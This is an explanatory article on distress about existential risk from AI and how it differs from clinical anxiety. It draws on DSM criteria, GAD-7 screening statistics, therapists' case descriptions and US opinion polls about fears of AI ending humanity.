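# Distress about existential risk from AI and other global problems, and how it differs from clinical anxiety

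## What is distress about existential risk, and what counts as clinical anxiety?

Distress about existential risk is painful emotion, such as fear, guilt, grief or hopelessness, in people who believe that something such as artificial intelligence (AI), a pandemic, nuclear war or climate change could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It is not a diagnosis. The anxiety disorder it most resembles is generalised anxiety disorder (GAD), which is excessive, hard-to-control worry about several matters. The two are easy to confuse because people use words such as "anxious" and "worried" for both.

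In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman in her thirties has read a lot about AI and thinks it may well kill everyone within ten years. Most nights she lies awake thinking about it. She still goes to work and does her job about as well as before. Nobody could tell from these facts alone whether she has an anxiety disorder.

Her belief is an estimate about the world. It may be right or wrong, and somebody else could hold it without losing sleep. When she lies awake thinking repeatedly, and mostly in words, about bad things that may happen, she is worrying. If her muscles are also tight and her heart is racing, she has anxiety, a wider state of apprehension that includes bodily tension and arousal as well as worry. Distress is broader still. It includes her fear, but also any grief about children she may never have or guilt that she isn't working on the problem, both of which she can feel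 without a racing heart. She has a disorder if a clinician judges that her symptoms are numerous, lasting and harmful enough to meet published criteria.

People fall at different points along this range. *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (Blashki, 2026) describes a patient who said, half-smiling, that they had anxiety about AI. Blashki, who teaches at the University of Melbourne, noticed persistent unease but no sign of clinical anxiety. A self-described English literature graduate seems worse off in *an appeal to people who are smarter than me please help me*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. The graduate spends "every free second" looking for experts' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in doom. Spending that much time suggests some loss of control over the worry, but it is far from enough for a diagnosis.

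### Two meanings of "existential"

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of the feared outcomes are of the second kind, such as one in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

Existential anxiety is an older, different idea. Philosophers and theologians from Kierkegaard to Tillich used "anxiety" for the unease of a person facing death, meaninglessness, guilt or fate in their own life. If researchers proved that AI was harmless, the woman's distress about existential risk from AI ought to fade, but any existential anxiety she has would remain, because she would still die one day and still have to decide what her life is for. The two can overlap. Someone who expects everyone to die in ten years also expects to die in ten years, and a person can worry both about the world (macro worry) and about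 themselves and people close to them (micro worry).

### Worry, and when it stops being normal

Most psychologists who study worry start from the work of Thomas Borkovec and colleagues, who defined it as "a chain of thoughts and images, negatively affect-laden and relatively uncontrollable" (quoted in Stewart, 2021, *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale*). The worrier is trying to mentally solve a problem whose outcome is uncertain and could be bad. Borkovec's group later described worry as mostly inner talk, with very little imagery.

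Borkovec argues that people keep worrying because worry works as avoidance. In *Anxiety and Related Disorders*, Barlow, Ellard and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Borkovec and Hu in which people who worried when they faced a stressful situation had less bodily arousal than people who didn't, perhaps because worrying distracted them. Worry is also rewarded when the feared event doesn't happen. A mother who lies awake worrying until her teenage daughter gets home safely can easily feel that the worrying helped. The daughter would have come home anyway, but the mother never finds that out, so she worries again next time.

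Worry about AI could plausibly bring the same relief from arousal, but it is less clear that it brings the same reward. The daughter is home by midnight, but someone worried about a forecast of catastrophe within ten years gets no such moment of relief, because each day shows only that it hasn't happened yet.

Fear, anxiety and depression each differ from worry. Fear is a response to a present threat, such as an intruder or, in an example from the Merck Manuals, a car spinning on ice. Anxiety is less tied to the timing of a threat and can come long before it. Depression, on Stewart's account, also involves worry but adds sadness, a low view of oneself and hopelessness, which means expecting a bad outcome that nothing one does can change. In research on eco-anxiety (distress about climate change or environmental damage), *Reliability generalization meta-analysis of the Climate Change Worry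 Scale* (Gezer, Yıldırım and İlhan, 2025) calls it incorrect to use "worry" and "anxiety" interchangeably, because anxiety also shows in the body and in behaviour. That distinction doesn't depend on the climate, so it also applies to AI.

Some worry is useful because it keeps attention on a threat and helps a person plan. According to Stewart, persistent, problematic worry covers a wider range of topics than normal worry, happens more often, lasts longer each time, and feels repetitive and uncontrollable. Stewart notes that it also makes people worse at solving the problem that set it off.

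There is fairly good evidence that people with GAD worry about more topics and have less control over their worry than other people who worry a lot. *Characteristics of worry in Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Hirsch, Mathews and colleagues, 2013) compared 35 volunteers who scored high on a worry questionnaire but did not have GAD with 32 people in treatment for GAD and 28 people with GAD who were not in treatment. Participants tried to focus on their breathing for five minutes, worried on purpose for five minutes, then focused on their breathing again. During the breathing periods, a tone sounded at random intervals, and participants reported what was on their minds. The high worriers averaged 1.86 negative intruding thoughts, compared with 3.27 for the untreated GAD group and 3.31 for the treated group. An assessor who did not know which group each person was in also rated the high worriers'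 intrusions as less negative. People in treatment for GAD worried about more topics than the high worriers did.

The three groups were small and were measured on a single day. Still, their overall worry scores were about the same, so it seems a person can worry a great deal and have more control over it than someone with GAD. The woman who lies awake over AI could be such a person.

She might also be someone who has always been anxious. Trait anxiety is a personality trait, a lasting tendency to feel anxious whatever the topic. The boundary between high trait anxiety and GAD is blurry. *The dual structure of anxiety* distinguishes them mostly by how controllable the worry feels and how much it disrupts daily life, and much less by the symptoms themselves.

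### The criteria for generalised anxiety disorder

American clinicians diagnose GAD with the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). The six criteria below come from the fifth edition's entry, *Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (American Psychiatric Association, 2013). Barnhill's *Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (2026) lists the same core requirements for the current text revision, DSM-5-TR.

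- Criterion A: the person has excessive anxiety and worry about a number of events or activities, on more days than not, for at least six months.
- Criterion B: the person finds the worry hard to control.
- Criterion C: at least three of six symptoms go with the worry, and some of them have been there on most days of those six months. The six are restlessness, tiring easily, trouble concentrating, irritability, tense muscles and disturbed sleep. For children one is enough.
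- Criterion D: the anxiety, worry or physical symptoms cause clinically significant distress, or they impair the person's social life, work or some other important part of life.
- Criterion E: a drug, a medication or a medical condition such as an overactive thyroid does not account for the symptoms.
- Criterion F: no other mental disorder explains them better. Worry confined to having panic attacks points to panic disorder, for example, and worry confined to having a serious illness points to illness anxiety disorder.

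The woman in the example probably does not have GAD. As far as anyone knows, she worries only about AI, and Barnhill states that GAD does not centre on a single worry. People with the disorder tend to have many worries, which shift over time and include money, health, chores and car repairs. She has one of the six symptoms, disturbed sleep, and would need two more. Her regular attendance at work does not rule out GAD, because criterion D can be met by significant distress alone or by functional impairment, which means losing the ability to work, study, sleep or keep up relationships because of symptoms. If her worry spread to her savings and her parents' health, if she couldn't control it, and if she grew tense and irritable and stayed that way for six months, the answer could well change.

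In the manual's explanatory text, worry is "excessive" when its intensity, duration or frequency is out of proportion to how likely or how bad the feared event is. A clinician therefore has to assess the danger as well as the patient. Ruscio, Rassaby and colleagues (2024), in *The case for eliminating excessive worry as a requirement for generalized anxiety*, point out that there is no accepted standard for judging whether worry is excessive, that clinical raters often disagree about it, and that DSM-5 leaves open who should decide. The judgement is even harder when experts disagree about the danger itself, as they do about a catastrophe from AI.

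Ruscio and colleagues also measured how requiring worry to be "excessive" affects the number of people counted as having GAD. They used interviews with 133,614 adults from 28 surveys around the world. Interviewers asked people who worried about several topics whether their worry had ever been excessive, unreasonable or much stronger than it should have been. Some said no but met every other criterion for GAD. Counting them as cases raises the share of people who have GAD at some point in their lives from 2.6% to 4.0%. Their cases were somewhat milder on average, but those who met the other criteria in the past year reported 30 days in that year when they could not work or carry on as normal, compared with 33 days for people who called their worry excessive.

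Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the requirement should be dropped. Their data are good evidence that worry can disable people who consider it reasonable. They are weaker evidence that the worry was in proportion, because respondents judged their own worry and a lifelong worrier may have little to compare it with. Both groups worried about societal problems to a similar degree, but the most common topic in each was money, so the result may not apply to people who fear extinction.

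### What a questionnaire score can show

A diagnosis requires an interview, but most studies of distress use questionnaires because thousands of people can fill one in cheaply. The usual questionnaire for anxiety is the GAD-7. People rate how often seven problems have bothered them in the past two weeks: nervousness, worry they can't stop, too much worry about different things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability, and a feeling that something awful might happen. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 21. Scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety, and 10 is the usual cut-off for a probable case.

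The seven items don't match the DSM criteria exactly. For example, none of them covers sleep, so the woman's bad nights would not add to her score. The PHQ-9, the companion questionnaire for depression, does include sleep, along with low mood, hopelessness and thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Its nine items are scored in the same way, up to a total of 27. A high score indicates probable depression, which a clinician still has to confirm.

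Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, tested the GAD-7 on patients at 15 primary care clinics in the United States. Two mental health professionals telephoned 965 of the patients within a week and interviewed them for GAD without knowing their scores. Of the 73 patients they diagnosed with GAD, 89% had scored 10 or more (the test's sensitivity). Of the rest, 82% had scored below 10 (its specificity).

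Those figures are good for a seven-question form, but GAD is uncommon. Barnhill puts it at 3 to 4% of Americans in a given year. Suppose 10,000 people fill in the GAD-7 and 3% of them have the disorder.

| | Has GAD | Does not have GAD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 10 or more | 267 | 1,746 | 2,013 |
| Scores below 10 | 33 | 7,954 | 7,987 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,013 people who screen positive, 267 have GAD, or about 13%. The test wrongly flags only 18% of people without GAD, but that group is so large that false positives far outnumber true cases. Raising the cut-off to 15, where Spitzer and colleagues found 48% sensitivity and 95% specificity, increases the share to about 23% but misses more than half of the people with GAD. A score below 10 is much more informative to a clinician, since only 33 of the 7,987 people in that range have GAD.

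The example's error rates come from people who were visiting a doctor, and a healthier group might well produce fewer false alarms. But false alarms were common in the clinics too. 23% of patients scored 10 or more, and only 29% of those high scorers who were interviewed had GAD. Spitzer and colleagues themselves write that the scale gives only "probable diagnoses".

Many of the people the questionnaire wrongly flags for GAD are presumably still unhappy. Patients who scored between 10 and 14 reported that symptoms had interfered with their usual activities on about 11 days in the previous three months, compared with about 4 days for patients who scored below 5. Some may have another disorder or just be having a bad month. Among patients who scored 10 or more, a third had had symptoms for less than the six months required for a diagnosis. Two weeks of frightening news about AI could in principle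 raise someone's score to 10.

Studies that use these questionnaires mostly report correlations or odds ratios. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together. Spitzer and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.75 between GAD-7 scores and scores on a version of the PHQ-9 without the suicide item. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. In those clinics, 9% of women and 4% of men had GAD, so the odds ratio for women compared with men was about 2.4. Neither number shows whether one thing caused the other.

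## How does the distress show up in people?

People distressed about existential risk tell therapists about guilt over taking a day off, indecision about having children, and loneliness among relatives who can't see why anyone would lose sleep over AI. The seven items of the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire, cover none of these. Most descriptions of this distress come from a handful of therapists.

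One of them, Igor Ivanov, treats people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to stop advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. In 2023 Ivanov described six patterns among these clients, illustrating each with one client. Some feel that nothing matters except AI, and some feel that they have no control over it. Others feel alienated from people who don't care, burn out, think they aren't good enough to help, or wonder whether they are overreacting. Ivanov clearly made up the clients' names, which run alphabetically from Alex to Francesca, and therapists who write about clients normally change other details too, to protect their privacy, so outsiders can't check the cases.

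Ivanov gave no numbers either. When a reader asked whether the problems were specific to AI safety, Ivanov said they weren't, but that clients in AI safety have them much more often than other clients. This is one therapist's impression of people who sought help. It is decent evidence that the patterns exist, but almost no evidence of how common they are.

### Thoughts about doom and about what is worth doing

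Alex is an engineer at a start-up trying to slow ageing. He believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, will either destroy humanity or create a utopia in which nobody ages. Either way his job seems pointless, so he quits. He also wonders whether to bother investing, exercising or even flossing.

Alex's argument depends on AGI arriving soon and having extreme effects, but those effects needn't be bad. The prospect of utopia alone is enough to make an anti-ageing job look futile, and someone who expected AI to go wonderfully could stop flossing for the same reason. If AGI is thirty years away, Alex will still need healthy teeth. Ivanov's explanation is that nobody knows what the world will look like after AGI, so it is very hard to tell which actions will turn out to have mattered, and this uncertainty can cause anxiety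 and depression. Ivanov also sees Alex's trouble as a worse version of the ordinary problem of finding meaning in life, which would mean Alex has existential anxiety as well as distress about existential risk.

Bella's thoughts are about control. She has recently learned that nobody knows for sure how to align AGI (get it to pursue the goals people intend). She thinks the danger is extreme and that she can do nothing about it. She can't tell whether she has one year or five, and she wonders whether AI might improve so fast at the end that no one would understand what was happening. Ivanov says she was already an anxious person, so AI may be a new subject for her high trait anxiety. If so, solving the alignment problem would cheer her up only until she found something else to worry about.

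Francesca, an academic computer scientist, finds the arguments for existential risk from AI solid, but AI isn't her speciality, so she looks up what the leading researchers think. Some are worried, but many others aren't, and regard those who are as weirdos. This leaves her confused. She half suspects that she believes the arguments only because she hasn't seen what is wrong with them, or doubts them only because of social pressure. Her doubt about the danger doesn't seem to bring her relief.

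People who have built their careers around the problem can have a similar doubt, with more to lose. They may believe that their work has enormously high stakes and also that they could be wrong about AI and wasting their working lives. Luisa Rodriguez, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers aimed at large global problems, described this doubt in a 2026 podcast episode.

### Excitement, guilt and grief

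Some of the feelings are pleasant, at least at first. Rodriguez felt a high when she became convinced that existential risks were real, because she had learned something important that few people took seriously and had a chance to work on it. She also enjoyed the ideas themselves, almost like a good science-fiction novel, which she finds awkward to admit.

Before the episode, Rodriguez had spoken to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, and she gathered from them that this early excitement is fairly common. Her account is second-hand and isn't only about AI. The therapists' clients also worry about pandemics, and some of the distress she describes is about animals on factory farms, which is not an existential risk. But the reasons for the excitement probably apply to AI too. Her guest Spencer Greenberg, who runs a website on clear thinking and has co-written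 a book on self-improvement, pointed out that people are drawn to special knowledge about the fate of the world whatever its subject, and that it gives their lives meaning and often a community.

Guilt seems to have the same cause. Someone who believes they can help prevent extinction can always ask why they are playing a board game instead. One respondent to a survey by Greenberg's team wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough", because the need is effectively unlimited. Rodriguez traced some of her own guilt to a belief that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. She called this "a bit of a saviour complex" and said that, realistically, a few extra hours of her work each week would not decide the outcome. Greenberg was less sure that feeling special was the main cause. People can also feel guilty because they have set themselves a moral standard, such as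 an 80-hour week, they would never demand of anyone else.

People outside the field can feel guilty too. A parent who replied to Ivanov's list had learned how serious the threat from AI might be only after the birth of a second child. The parent felt responsible for the children's future suffering and knew this was irrational, but couldn't stop thinking about it. Nothing the parent did seemed likely to make the children safer, so there was no useful work to feel guilty about avoiding.

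Ezra feels inadequate. He has just finished a degree in which he did research on transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, and he wants to work on AI safety. The people already in the field seem so brilliant that for a long time he hardly dares to apply. When he does, every organisation rejects him, and other applicants tell him they were rejected too. He has bills to pay, so he takes a job unrelated to safety, which makes him sad. Ivanov calls this impostor syndrome, the fear of being less capable than everyone supposes, but that is only part of it, because dozens of clever young people really were competing for each post. Plenty of people who want to be actors or historians would recognise the feeling, but with AI there is also the thought that the rejection might matter to people other than Ezra.

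Some people also feel grief, even though nobody has died. Rodriguez suspects that people who grieve over extinction are thinking of what living people would miss and of all the people who would never exist. The grief can be mixed with fear that they or their families will die, though Greenberg noted that even people with no interest in existential risk differ enormously in how often they think about death. In his research on the general population, some people thought about it five times a day and others went more than a year without thinking about it.

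According to the therapists Rodriguez consulted, people can become hopeless as they discover that the problem is harder than they had thought. Some conclude that humanity is doomed and that their efforts don't matter. But a couple of Greenberg's respondents said that working on the problem had improved their mental health, and complained that the survey had no option for this. One of them had been hopeless before starting the work.

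### A constant state of emergency

After the early excitement, Rodriguez said, some people enter "a kind of chronic, low-grade emergency state". They are regularly aware that humanity is in danger, so their threat response never quite switches off. They are hypervigilant, constantly scanning for danger, and they compulsively check news sites and X. They feel they can't slow down because there is a crisis and little time to deal with it.

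Greenberg described hypervigilance as preparation for drastic action. It helps a person who is about to run from something, but it is bad for the body if it lasts for months, and he said that it can upset digestion. Ordinary grief, by contrast, comes and goes. A few days after a death, a bereaved person may eat breakfast without thinking about the loss and be in tears by the afternoon. These breaks let people get on with daily life. Someone in a permanent state of alarm has few of them, and trouble switching off after work was the most common complaint in Greenberg's survey.

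The evidence about physical effects is the weakest. Neither Rodriguez nor Greenberg claims to be an expert on mental health and existential risk, and nobody in these accounts measured anyone's sleep, heart rate or muscle tension. Greenberg said that he has been a worrier all his life and that worrying used to spoil his weekends. In someone like him, thinking about AI could trigger a state of alarm that something else would have triggered anyway.

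People also check the news repeatedly, returning to X when a company releases an impressive model or someone says in an interview that AGI is closer than they had thought. Greenberg compared this to a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Flying so often should have reduced his fear, but he constantly follows the weather forecast and cancels if it looks doubtful. He stays afraid because he learns from each safe landing that flying is safe as long as he checks the weather. Borkovec gives a similar account of worry, in which people credit their worrying with preventing disasters that were never going to happen.

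Rodriguez raised the objection that existential risks, unlike flying, really are dangerous. She replied that following every update doesn't make anybody safer, however large the risk is. Greenberg guessed, off the cuff, that at least 97% of the time a news story only reminds readers of a danger they already knew about. The argument seems right for most people, but less clearly so for a researcher whose job is to follow new models. That researcher may not know whether reading an article at eleven at night is work or compulsion.

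Checking can also begin as avoidance. Greenberg observed that people often open social media to get away from something bothering them, or to relax after work, and then find something new to stress about.

Overwork is the other common behaviour. Dmitry, an undergraduate, thinks about AI safety all day, even when he isn't working on it. He pushes himself harder than ever and neglects the rest of his life until he burns out. At first he doesn't understand what has happened to him. Then he becomes depressed, because he can no longer do the one thing he thinks matters. The therapists told Rodriguez about a similar cycle of sprints and crashes among people who had been in the field longer. One survey respondent had swung between frantic, anxious work and a deep burnout spent procrastinating. The procrastination is also avoidance, though it would look like laziness to a colleague who hadn't seen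 the frantic work.

People also overwork for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. Rodriguez first thought she found it hard to rest only because she wanted to do good. On reflection, she realized she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think she worked hard. In a community that respects long hours, some people would presumably overwork even if their work had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

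Some people have to stop working for a while. 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), relayed a Financial Times report that several staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, had taken leave because of mental difficulties. The report described anxiety and burnout among people who study the dangers of AI directly. Taking leave is a visible sign of functional impairment, which most of these accounts lack, but it doesn't show how much of the trouble came from fear of what AI might do and how much from a demanding job in a fast-moving field.

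### Children, careers and other people

The distress also changes people's life plans. Rodriguez said that some people who work on these risks are deciding whether to have children in the next few years, wait, or not have any. She said this was because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. This reason is separate from not wanting to bring a child into a world that may be about to end, and a person could hold either one alone. Someone whose concern is their career might have children later if AI turned out to develop slowly.

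The distress also affects decisions about money and work. Alex doubts whether he should invest, and he has already left his job. Not every such decision is a symptom. If Alex has good grounds to expect a transformed world within ten years, saving less for retirement follows reasonably from his beliefs. Giving up exercise is harder to defend, because he would benefit from it well before then.

Chang's distress concerns his relationships with other people. He works at an AI laboratory on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. AI safety has become part of his identity. He follows it on Twitter, in podcasts and on forums, and he has a tattoo of a paperclip, after a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. But he lives far from the cities where most people in the field work, and he has nobody to talk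 to about AI safety in person. When he tried explaining alignment to his family at his aunt's birthday party, they were a little curious but didn't much care, and he felt that they just didn't get it.

His relatives may have understood him. Someone else in the discussion of Ivanov's list compared these conversations to being told about global warming, when people agree that the issue is important but make little effort to do anything about it. Most people treat most disasters this way. But polite interest can feel lonelier than an argument to someone who expects the disaster soon. Rodriguez also mentioned friends and relatives who either don't understand the concern or don't care enough to change anything.

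The isolation can continue in therapy. Bella sees a psychotherapist who treats her fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious because even her therapist doesn't understand her. Ramaiz (2026), in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, reports something similar from conversations with researchers and from personal experience. People who work in AI tend to spend their first few sessions explaining their job and why it is unusual, and they come away feeling disconnected. Ramaiz is a clinician who is setting up a training course to fix this problem, and so has a reason to emphasize it, but the account fits Bella's case well.

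### Fear of extinction and fear of replacement

In 2026 therapists with no special connection to AI safety also began telling journalists about clients who were afraid of AI. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley psychotherapist who told the New York Times that discussing such fears was now a regular part of her working day. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career and that even clients outside the technology industry were affected. Coleman also quotes the therapist Mark Wilkes, who used, and may have coined, the phrase "techistential dread" for the dizzy feeling of not knowing whether the next advance will help people or threaten them.

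Thompson may well have meant something other than human extinction by "existential threat". The examples she gave Mousicos (2026), in *Psychotherapist Says Workers May Be Struggling With AI*, were about work, and people could have the same troubles without believing that AI could kill anyone. Her clients include founders, executives and employees of technology companies. Their employers had suddenly changed course to become AI companies, and the staff didn't always feel good about that. They constantly heard about job losses while needing a job to cover their living expenses. She had also noticed less motivation and ambition.

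The two articles are also weaker evidence than they appear, because both rely on Thompson. A therapist in Silicon Valley probably hears more about AI than a therapist almost anywhere else. Nobody has counted such clients yet, though Coleman may be right that their number will rise exponentially.

The term "AI anxiety" covers at least three fears: that AI will destroy humanity, that it will take a person's job and income, and that it will make them useless even if they still have an income. Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, hears the last of these from former clients and from readers of her work. In Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*, she recalls questions such as "Where do I fit now?" She thinks that AI stirs up older beliefs about not being good enough or not belonging. Blashki, the Melbourne doctor, says some people worry less about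 being replaced than about being "diminished", because others may stop valuing human creativity and effort once machines can produce writing and images in any quantity.

A clinician who hears only that a client is "anxious about AI" can't tell what the client fears. Proof that AI would never kill anyone would reassure Bella, at least for a while, but not an illustrator who fears losing commissions. A generous government income might help the illustrator, but not someone who wants to be needed. The fear of extinction is a macro worry, about the whole world including the worrier, while the fear of losing a job is mostly a micro worry, about one's own life.

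Fear of being replaced by AI may be no milder than fear of extinction. Barry (2026), in *AI anxiety is so widespread that veteran Microsoft researchers are having panic attacks*, attributes the attacks to the researchers' sense that they are making themselves obsolete. Neither Ivanov nor Rodriguez reports such a dramatic bodily symptom in connection with extinction. Job fears can also persist much as fear of a catastrophe does, with no obvious end, because a worker who keeps their job this year might still lose it to AI next year (Fortune, 2026). But according to Fortune, workers probably overestimate the immediate risk of layoffs, since global unemployment is at its lowest for decades. There is no comparable statistic against which to check fears of human extinction.

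Some of the expected harm from job loss is a reaction to the loss itself and has little to do with fear, unlike distress about extinction, which can only come before the event. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) predicts very high rates of depression, anxiety and disturbed identity if large parts of the population no longer have meaningful work.

Therapists may not be neutral observers either. In an article for the journal of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), a practitioner admits that therapists bring their own worries about AI into sessions, and that they are concerned about their own jobs while helping clients with theirs. A therapist who is nervous about being replaced by a chatbot might easily notice the same fear in a client but miss a less familiar one.

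Blashki writes that most people don't fear an AI apocalypse day to day, but that the fear surfaces when there is a big story about AI behaving unpredictably, such as the one in early 2026 about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If that is right, most of what general therapists hear is probably about being replaced by AI, and we can learn little from the press reports about distress over existential risk. But the two fears can occur together. Alex thinks AI may kill him, and also that it will make his work on ageing redundant.

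### Adolescents

The same ambiguity affects the little that clinicians have written about teenagers and AI. Edgington and Nelson (2026) say in *AI and Existential Dread* that health professionals are beginning to hear young people describe themselves as replaceable or unnecessary. Some feel inadequate after seeing AI produce better writing or art than theirs. They may ask why they should learn a skill that a machine already has, and lose motivation or any sense of purpose.

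Edgington and Nelson explain this with Erik Erikson's theory that adolescents form an identity by trying out values, goals and roles. A teenager who has started to think of herself as a writer could find it harder to keep doing so if a chatbot writes a better essay in ten seconds. They also cite Irvin Yalom's idea that everyone has to face meaninglessness and the prospect of not existing, and suggest that talk of AI dominance may make young people face these too early. Both explanations are plausible, but teenagers had many reasons to feel inadequate before AI, and the paper is a short commentary that describes no patients and has no data of its own.

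The "existential dread" that Edgington and Nelson describe is dread of having no purpose. They don't describe any adolescents who expect humanity to die out, but they warn that standard intake forms can miss fears of this sort, and they recommend open-ended questions. A sixteen-year-old may see no point in studying for exams because they think AI will have taken all the jobs by graduation, or because they think nobody will live to graduate. Their answer to a form question about loss of motivation would be the same in either case.

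## How common is it among the public?

Close to half of Americans told pollsters in spring 2026 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. No representative survey appears to have measured how many people are distressed about this possibility, and the polls that come closest mostly measure something milder.

A person may think a catastrophe is possible, be concerned about it, be distressed by it, or be impaired by it. Pollsters and headline writers often mix these up. The woman who lies awake over AI is distressed and, because she loses sleep, slightly impaired. One of her colleagues might agree that AI could kill everyone, tell a pollster so, and still sleep well.

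Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll in which most people thought that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers what looks like the same poll and reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

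### Believing that AI could end humanity

In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. Of these, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. But in the same poll, according to Android Central, 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence".

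Since 63% and 61% add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample called both outcomes likely. The two answers can both be true, because an AI system might escape human control without being cleverer than people. But many respondents probably hadn't thought about the questions for long, and may have chosen "somewhat likely" to express only weak agreement.

Other polls give much lower figures. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and some people may think AI could "destroy humanity" without killing everyone, but it is hard to say how much of the gap these differences explain.

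The Argument also asked voters for their top two political issues, and only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did include AI, so most people who prioritized AI seem to have had other reasons, such as jobs. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because someone could worry about AI every night and still care more about the cost of living when they vote.

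People are also less likely to name AI than older threats as a probable cause of human extinction. On 14–16 August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three events from a list as the most likely causes. Of these, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. Adults under 30 were about twice as likely as those over 65 to pick AI (21% against 11%).

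These figures show which threats people think are most likely relative to the others. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible can still pick three causes, and respondents didn't have to say how they felt about any of them. Three percent picked a zombie apocalypse, and some of them were presumably joking or clicking at random. Such answers make it hard to measure anything rare. If a similar poll found that 3% of people couldn't work because of their fear of AI, it would be difficult to tell whether any of those answers were true.

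### Being concerned about it

The best series of polls on concern comes from YouGov, which has asked for years how concerned people are, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race". In 2023, 19% of the 20,810 American adults polled were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, the figures were 18% and 27%. The share of concerned people was almost the same despite three years of enormous improvement in AI, although YouGov had found a rise during 2025.

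In spring 2026, 45% of respondents were concerned about extinction, while 27% called it likely in The Argument's poll a couple of months later. These results may be consistent, because "How concerned are you about the possibility?" can mean either "how much does this bother you, given how likely you think it is?" or "how bad would it be?" Anyone who answers the second question ought to be very concerned, because human extinction would be very bad. A parent may be concerned about meningitis in this sense but hardly ever think about it.

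Concern seems to have risen in September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. The poll followed widely reported warnings about AI agents going rogue, and a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company had just estimated a more than one in ten chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

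But news is probably only part of why Quinnipiac's figure is so much higher than YouGov's. It is easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. YouGov also let people say they were not sure, and 18% did. Leaving them out raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54%. Almost everyone in Quinnipiac's poll gave a definite answer.

Clearer evidence of change comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so the difference probably has something to do with politics, including whom they trust, what they read, and what they think of the companies and the government. People's poll answers can partly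 express which political side they are on, which is less likely to be true of a symptom of distress such as lying awake.

Answers also depend on what a question brings to mind. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of people were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with the 45% who were concerned about AI that spring. Logically, the first figure should be higher, because "a technology" includes both AI and nuclear weapons. The four-point gap could be chance, but many people still seem to have no settled level of concern about extinction and to work out an answer when a pollster asks.

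### Being distressed or impaired by it

YouGov's spring 2026 poll also asked the same people how they felt about advances in AI. From a list that allowed multiple answers, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but 23% chose "scared" and 14% "overwhelmed". As many people were hopeful as scared. Women were more likely than men to be scared (27% against 19%) and much more likely to be overwhelmed (20% against 8%).

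This is the closest these polls come to measuring distress, but it is about AI in general, and people may be scared of AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In the same poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45% about the replacement of human jobs, compared with 18% about the end of the human race. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports similar results from a non-representative sample of 403 people recruited online. Of 16 possible worries about AI, they rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control the highest.

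| What people said | Share of Americans | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% | Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of registered voters | The Argument, May–June 2026 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | YouGov, March–April 2026 |
| Very concerned that AI will end the human race | 18% | Same YouGov poll |
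| Scared by advances in AI, for any reason | 23% | Same YouGov poll |
| Overwhelmed by advances in AI, for any reason | 14% | Same YouGov poll |
| Distressed by the prospect of extinction from AI | Unknown | None found |
| Impaired by that distress | Unknown | None found |

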